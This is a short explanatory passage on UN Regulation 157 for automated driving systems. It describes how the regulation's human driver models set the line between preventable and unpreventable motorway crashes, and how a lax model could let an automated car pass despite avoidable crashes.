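One earlier UN rule, Regulation 157, does specify models of human behaviour. It uses them to set a standard for the car, not to simulate traffic. The regulation was adopted in 2021 and covers systems that drive a car in limited conditions. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that for three types of motorway event, the regulation provides two models to separate preventable crashes from unpreventable ones. The automated system has to avoid the preventable ones, so an unrealistic model changes the pass mark. If the modelled driver brakes later than a careful human would, some avoidable crashes will count as unavoidable, and a car could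 pass despite having them.
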